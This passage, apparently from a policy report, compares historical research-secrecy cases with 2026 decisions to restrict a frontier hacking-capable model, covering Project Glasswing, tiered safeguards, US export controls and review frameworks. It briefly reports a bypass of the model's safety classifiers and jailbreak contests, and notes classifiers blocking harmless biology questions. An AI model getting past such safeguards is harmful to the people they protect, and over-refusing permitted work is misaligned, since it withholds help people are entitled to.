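The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated corporate network, where a full takeover required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,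 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The tests therefore show that the model could attack weakly protected systems it already had access to, but not how well it would do against good defences.

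The model's lead varied by skill. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests, most of them on writing exploits, into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false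 alarms. The case for restricting the model therefore rests mainly on its ability to exploit flaws, which had worried Anthropic most.

### Who received access

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving the model to defenders first. Its eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. They were to share what they learned with one another where they could. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source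 software.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

Anthropic also had to withhold the flaws until someone had repaired them. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a text, from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. When Anthropic later publishes its description of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the same description in April. Breit's committee gave physicists much the same protection in 1940 by keeping the original dates on their papers. Unlike Google's zero-knowledge proof, which was meant to show that its circuits were real, a hash does not prove that a flaw is real,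 but it also gives rivals no performance figure to aim for.

Unlike Google, Anthropic also set a time limit. Its policy follows the software industry's usual practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix is available, whichever comes first.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

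Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws in them. People, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

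The number of repairs is low partly because most of the 90-day periods had not run out. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow its reports because they could not keep up. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Companies could fix their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had already released, to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

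The outside checks make the discoveries hard to dismiss as hype. The gain in safety is harder to judge, because the figures do not show which flaws attackers would have found or how many users had installed the repairs. Keeping the model from attackers gave defenders time, but by May a shortage of people to check and fix code limited what they could do with it.

### From one restricted model to two tiers

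On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers examine requests to Fable. If a request appears to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and Fable informs the user. The classifiers also look for distillation, which is training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions would trigger the classifiers. It also began recording all use of both models, retaining each record for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

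Members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give selected biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. Each approved organisation therefore gets only the access that fits its work. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

The general release came sooner than Anthropic had led people to expect. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it considered its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Axios remarked on how quickly the public release had followed the first statement. The US government, AISI and private testers had been trying to break the safeguards for weeks, so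 that statement may have been out of date. Over 1,000 hours of attempts in an external contest had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US government directive. It objected to the directive in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and later restored the models. In September it again released two tiers, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and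 moved Glasswing members into it.

The two-tier system resembles the NSABB's plan for redacting the H5N1 papers, which failed partly because nobody would vet the readers. Anthropic can vet its users and withdraw their access, without ever giving them the model's weights. However, Fable, the reduced version, initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, including harmless ones, and Anthropic conceded that its safeguards were stricter than ideal.

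### Who decides and who benefits

Anthropic decided in April that its model was too dangerous to release, and in June that its safeguards had solved the problem. It stood to gain from both decisions, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. OpenAI had been suspected of seeking publicity in the same way when it held back GPT-2. The evidence for Anthropic's claim was better, since AISI and Epoch AI both confirmed a large advance. The independent developer Simon Willison also accepted the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

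Who should choose the model's users is a separate question from whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such work. In June it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Neither the body nor the legal process existed when Anthropic picked its partners.

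Glasswing's partners gained an advantage over everyone else. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Anthropic answers that billions of people depend on those companies' software and benefit when it becomes safer. This argument is convincing for an operating system or a browser, but less so for a bank. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which did not help the customers of smaller banks without access.

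The expansion in June reduced this unfairness but could not remove it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 organisations had them.

### How soon others caught up

Some critics thought there was little to protect. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had presented. These studies support Epoch AI's doubts about vulnerability discovery, but recognising a flaw is much easier than building a working attack from it.

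OpenAI was the first rival to come close. AISI reported that GPT-5.5, also introduced in April, took over the simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Epoch AI argues that people who called the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with that early version, or using tests on which both scored near the maximum. On harder tests of exploit writing, the version that Glasswing partners received clearly outperformed GPT-5.5.

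Open-weight models matter more, because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw access. Uren (2026) was premature in arguing on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that their progress had made the restriction pointless. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, so it was still well short of Mythos Preview. But the gap had been wider, at six to ten months, for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, could attempt a whole simulated attack for an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

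The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. British and American government testers published their results for the model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Epoch AI's index later put another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

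In October, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guessed that more people and money were going into repairs, and noted reports that emergency security teams were under strain. Because the surge was in disclosed flaws rather than attacks, it could reflect progress by defenders as well as growing danger.

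Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so by November, about seven months after the announcement, anyone could download roughly the capability that Anthropic had restricted in April. On 2 June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, and at least one had one after about four.

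Seven months is longer than the two months that Google's circuits stayed secret, and long enough for an organisation with sufficient staff to repair many flaws. Organisations outside Glasswing had the same seven months, but for most of it they had to search their code with weaker models or with a model that blocked much of the work.

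## Government testing of frontier models before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, examines AI models for dangerous capabilities before customers or the public receive them. It does this pre-deployment testing under voluntary agreements with AI companies. CAISI was already testing models like Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic was choosing who could use that model, but it had no power to act on the results.

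The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

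CAISI's testers look for capabilities that matter to national security. Developers often give them a version with weakened safeguards or none, which shows what a user could do after getting past the normal ones. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI can tell a company what it found, but the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements", so it cannot delay or stop a release. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers had the same limit. The total of 40 includes tests done after release, and NIST did not report how often the tests led a company to change a model.

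Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. The centre later published the Kimi K3 assessment with British testers. In October it partnered on a test of chemistry risks, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a tool for government agencies. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. By then NIST was calling the centre CAISSI, as in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

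### The abandoned draft of May 2026

On 21 May, about three hours before President Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models, the White House called off the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead.

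Trump signed a nearly identical order 12 days later. The draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have given the government access to models for up to 90 days, and the signed order cut that limit to 30. The signed order also named the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult, while the draft had named only the director of NIST. Both versions contain the same sentence ruling out compulsory licensing, so the signed order added no legal protection against Sacks's main worry.

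The shorter period did reduce the burden on developers and reviewers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would have been waiting at any time if reviews took the full 90 days, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

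Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the classified cyber test, choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for reviewing covered models.

When a developer asks whether a model is covered, the NSA's director decides after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners receive the model early so they can strengthen the computer systems of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies.

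In the White House text, the 30 days end when the partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that followed every step could wait longer than a month before selling the model to everyone.

The order also sets no standard for passing the review and does not specify what should happen if the examination goes badly. The threshold that determines which models the government examines concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

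Two standard clauses in the order's general provisions narrow the effect of its promise of no compulsory licensing. One preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the promise does not stop an agency from restricting a model under a different law. Under the other, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company cannot sue to enforce the promise. The promise therefore limits only how officials may read the order's section on frontier models.

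A shortage of people to fix software flaws had slowed Project Glasswing. The order also addressed this shortage by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

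The government had acted after another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop calls the findings the Amazon report. The bypass reportedly unlocked cyber capabilities that Fable was supposed to block, such as writing working exploits. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

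The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials often use such private letters for computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

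Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they identified three weaknesses in its legal case. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. And it had applied a rule about military intelligence in named countries to every foreigner. The second weakness looks the most serious, because a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

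Export law was the power that Branscomb had wanted watched in the 1980s. The Anthropic letter was also a narrow list-based rule, naming only two models from one company. If Anthropic was right that its competitors had the same weakness, the rule did not address most of the danger. Outsiders could not check this claim because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. Some suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February.

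The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as Lutnick confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Fable became available again the next day, after almost three weeks. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Lifting the controls probably left the court little to decide, as had happened in the cases about *The Progressive* and Fouchier's export licence.

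Before it could regain its market, Anthropic had to train new classifiers to detect and block the techniques in the Amazon report. Anthropic says they block those techniques 99.9 per cent of the time, and CAISI tested them. This is a better outcome than most reviews in this history achieved, because the reviewers got a specific fault repaired. But the figure covers only the reported techniques, and the company expected the classifiers to interrupt more harmless coding work. Defenders also lost access to the models while they were switched off. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic also offered the government wider early access to its models. The company therefore regained its market partly by agreeing to the kind of access that the June order had called voluntary.

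### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the US government asked for a staggered release, with officials approving each customer's access. OpenAI agreed and gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as possible. The administration approved the release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days late. Later that month, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

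The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal policy institute and a frequent critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, also saw a de facto licensing regime taking shape. The description seems fair for June and July. A request is hard to refuse when the official making it has just taken a competitor's product off the market, and OpenAI waited for permission before it launched. It is harder to tell whether the practice has continued. The government does not appear to have published a list of the models it has reviewed since, and there seems to be no public record of officials delaying another American release.

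### The framework nobody may read

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies, and the White House indicated that it would not publish the text.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies share the review, store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. They also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That makes the tests more relevant to what the public will receive,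 but a serious problem found so late is hard to fix, as it was with the H5N1 papers.

According to the same account, the framework limits the use of a model by "employees" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover a company's use of a powerful model before anyone outside has it, which most proposals miss. But the June order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, so without the framework's text it is unclear whether the rule covers the developer's staff or only federal employees.

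The government has given little explanation for the secrecy. The official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them. There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, since a published test could help developers train models to score below the threshold and could show adversaries which skills American officials fear most. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the case for secrecy does not extend to the procedure, because knowing how to apply for a review or how long it will take gives a developer no dangerous knowledge.

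### Complaints from smaller and open-weight developers

Accounts of the August meeting differ. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that some smaller companies attended along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A company that was left out has to guess whether its next model will qualify, while its larger competitors can plan around the rules.

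The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This spares their developers a month's delay, which could help those trying to catch up with the leaders. Some developers still see the exclusion as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

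The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is also hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so review before release is most valuable for these models. Including them would not have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its Chinese developer had no reason to volunteer. But American developers also publish open weights, and the government could have asked them to take part.

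In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the government the same month. But around the end of October the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

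The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation also proposes that NIST publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner.

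### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a law. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She argued that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She had also drafted a Great American AI Act with Representative Jay Obernolte. That draft appeared in the same week of June as OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with the government's power over dangerous models. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

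The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. In Daniel Bernstein's case, the appeals judges found that the encryption rules lacked much the same safeguards, and the letter to Anthropic had similar faults. Such a statute would give the government more formal power than Executive Order 14409 does, but developers might still prefer it to a private letter that takes effect immediately.

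### Documents and reports in the European Union and California

The European Union and California have binding laws on frontier models, but neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing one. The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Many leading companies have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale.

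The Commission does not have to approve the report, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models, which the American framework reportedly excludes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over $10^{26}$ operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed it. They must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives no official the power to delay or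 block a model's release. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing state AI rules, but such an order cannot repeal a state law.

These approaches would have treated the Fable case very differently. Under California's law, Anthropic would have published its report, launched the model and later reported the bypass if it counted as a critical incident. The European Commission could have ordered the model's withdrawal, but only under published rules, and Anthropic could have appealed to the EU's courts. Both systems depend heavily on the developer's own tests. When an American company volunteers for review, government testers also examine its model before launch, which is probably more useful for finding a dangerous capability than the company's own report.

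## Which features of the precedents carry over to AI

The table compares ten cases from 1940 to 2026. Where a reviewer held something back, the last column gives the time until it became public or someone else matched it.

| Case | Reviewer | Trigger | Power | Withheld | Time until public or matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy, 1940–46 and 1979 | Breit's committee; a federal judge | Papers on uranium; an article on the hydrogen bomb | Voluntary in 1940; court order in 1979 | Fission and plutonium papers; Morland's article | Up to about five years; about six months |
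| Cryptography, from 1981 | NSA | Manuscripts that authors sent in | Requests only | Very few papers | Perhaps a few months for Merkle's ciphers |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974; mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists in the field | Named kinds of experiment | Public appeal | Experiments, not results | Seven months; no end date |
| Biology journals, from 2003 | Editors, sometimes with the NSABB | Security worries about a manuscript | Refusal or requests for changes | Almost nothing | About a month for the paper on botulinum toxin in milk |
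| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | NSABB | Government referral | Advice | Methods and mutations | About four and six months after the advice |
| US oversight of biology, 2012–25 | Universities, funding agencies, HHS | Listed agents and effects; enhanced pandemic pathogens | Control of federal money | Funding for some projects | No result to release |
| US funding ban, 2026 | Funding agencies and a national board | Seven outcomes, any agent | Control of federal money | Funding | No end date |
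| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | Google | Objections to publishing | Ownership | Circuit designs | About two months |
| GPT-2, 2019; Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | OpenAI; Anthropic | The developer's own view of the risk | Ownership | Full model weights; general access | About six months; about seven months |
| Government testing of AI, 2026 | CAISI, NSA, Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements; a reported bypass | Requests, with export controls in reserve | Public access to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 13 days; almost three weeks |

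Legal power does little to explain the differences in the last column. Breit's committee had no legal power and held papers for up to five years, while a federal injunction failed within about six months. The number of outsiders who could reach the same result and wanted to publish it mattered more. In AI, those outsiders include well-funded companies in several countries, so a developer that withholds a capability should expect to gain months rather than years.

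### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A long delay may not be useful, because the withheld result might also have helped people protect themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing a result does more to help misuse or protection. The paper followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. Its framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider scientific and economic benefits of openness.

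How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. It also depends on whether they can use it. They have to notice and understand the work, and may need money, equipment or skills that a paper does not supply. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it.

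A warning also adds little if defenders already know about the problem. If they don't, the benefit depends on how many more people the warning prompts to look for a solution and whether a good one exists. There may be none if the weakness is basic to the system or the attack can overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution has to reach the people at risk. A company can change its website for every user at once, but replacing locks or changing habits requires action from millions of people.

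Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Instead, they ask researchers to choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow. This rule is sensible for a field that can agree on a policy, but less helpful to a single company, because it cannot bind its competitors and needs to know when they will catch up.

### A software flaw, a pathogen and a model's weights

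Publishing a software flaw usually favours defenders once the manufacturer has had time to respond. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. AI has weakened the case for publishing. Project Glasswing found flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that an attacker can work from a laptop and use AI in place of the skilled people whose scarcity used to limit the number of attacks.

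A method for making a pathogen more dangerous is worse for defenders, because knowing about a threat may not lead to protection. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and decades of research have not produced a vaccine for HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about uranium enrichment, that a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. However, using a pathogen result takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which keeps the Goldilocks zone fairly small.

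Releasing a model's weights helps a wider range of people than publishing a scientific insight, which mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. The weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model, and who need little besides computers to run it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove an open model's safeguards.

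How much defenders gain from the weights depends on the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking mainly of attacks on social habits, such as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people's trust in a familiar voice can't be patched. Detection is only a partial answer. The researchers who built the fake-news model GROVER found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to catch. Defenders gain more from a model that finds software flaws, since they can run it on their own code. But the same weights may contain knowledge of dangerous biology, and a developer who did not keep that out of training cannot hold it back afterwards.

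Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication would promote misuse more than prevent it. They argued from examples rather than measurements. People who disagree about a release can still use the factors they identified to find where they differ.

### What a delay is worth

Withholding research helps only until attackers obtain the same capability, and only to the extent that defenders use that time. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The following calculation is illustrative.

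Suppose organisations need $D$ months of steady work to protect their systems against a new hacking model. Attackers obtain an equivalent model after $R$ months, and defenders use a share $s$ of that time. Exposure is the number of unprotected systems multiplied by the months they remain open to attack.

If the developer publishes at once, the unprotected share falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over $D$ months, which makes a triangle on a graph. A delay lets defenders do $sR$ months of work before attacks begin. The triangle then becomes lower and shorter in the same proportion, so the share of exposure that the delay prevents is

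$$B = 1-\left(1-\frac{sR}{D}\right)^2$$

as long as $sR$ is no greater than $D$. After that, every system is already safe and further delay adds nothing. The table assumes that the work takes 12 months.

| Share of the time that defenders use | Attackers catch up after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 56% | 83% | 97% |
| Half | 16% | 31% | 50% | 66% |
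| A quarter | 8% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These periods are realistic. The two-month and seven-month columns match the cases of Google's circuits and Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in overall capability since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones.

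A four-month delay that defenders use fully prevents more exposure than a seven-month delay of which they use only half. Restricting access can itself reduce the share of the delay that defenders use ($s$), because organisations without the model may be unable to find their own flaws.

The benefit disappears if defenders do nothing or if the attackers already have the capability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the policy institute CSIS, reports that, by most assessments, China already has comparable cyber models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Withholding may therefore give defenders no extra time against one of the most capable attackers, though it could still hinder criminals. The benefit also shrinks when protection is slow. If the work takes five years, defenders who make full use of a seven-month head start prevent only 22 per cent of the exposure.

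Secrecy can even do harm. If attackers have the capability and nobody tells the defenders, each month of secrecy leaves the defenders exposed for another month. The calculation also leaves out the good people could have done with the model, and it treats all months as equally dangerous, although attacks might be most frequent at the start.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. A developer can delay wide release, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability so that defenders can start work before it exists. Forecasting does not withhold a model from anyone. Toner thinks a permanent restriction would fail because the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly. Similarly, if a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

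### Money, testing and use inside the company

Oversight of biology works mainly through grants, which frontier AI companies do not need. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede this weakness in their proposal to apply the DURC framework to AI, and add that developers in other countries may escape one government's rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) found it unclear what legal authority a president would have to make companies submit to vetting. Export controls briefly gave the government some power over Anthropic, but on disputed legal grounds. Control over one's own results does carry over, and a company has more of it than a university because it can forbid its staff to publish.

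Reviewers of AI also learn less from a research plan, because it is hard to tell from a plan to train a general-purpose model which dangerous skills the model will acquire. In this respect AI is closer to the mousepox experiment than to the H5N1 work. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, 12 companies had published policies for testing models for signs of approaching dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. This resembles the duty in the 2026 biology policy to stop and report research that becomes dangerous.

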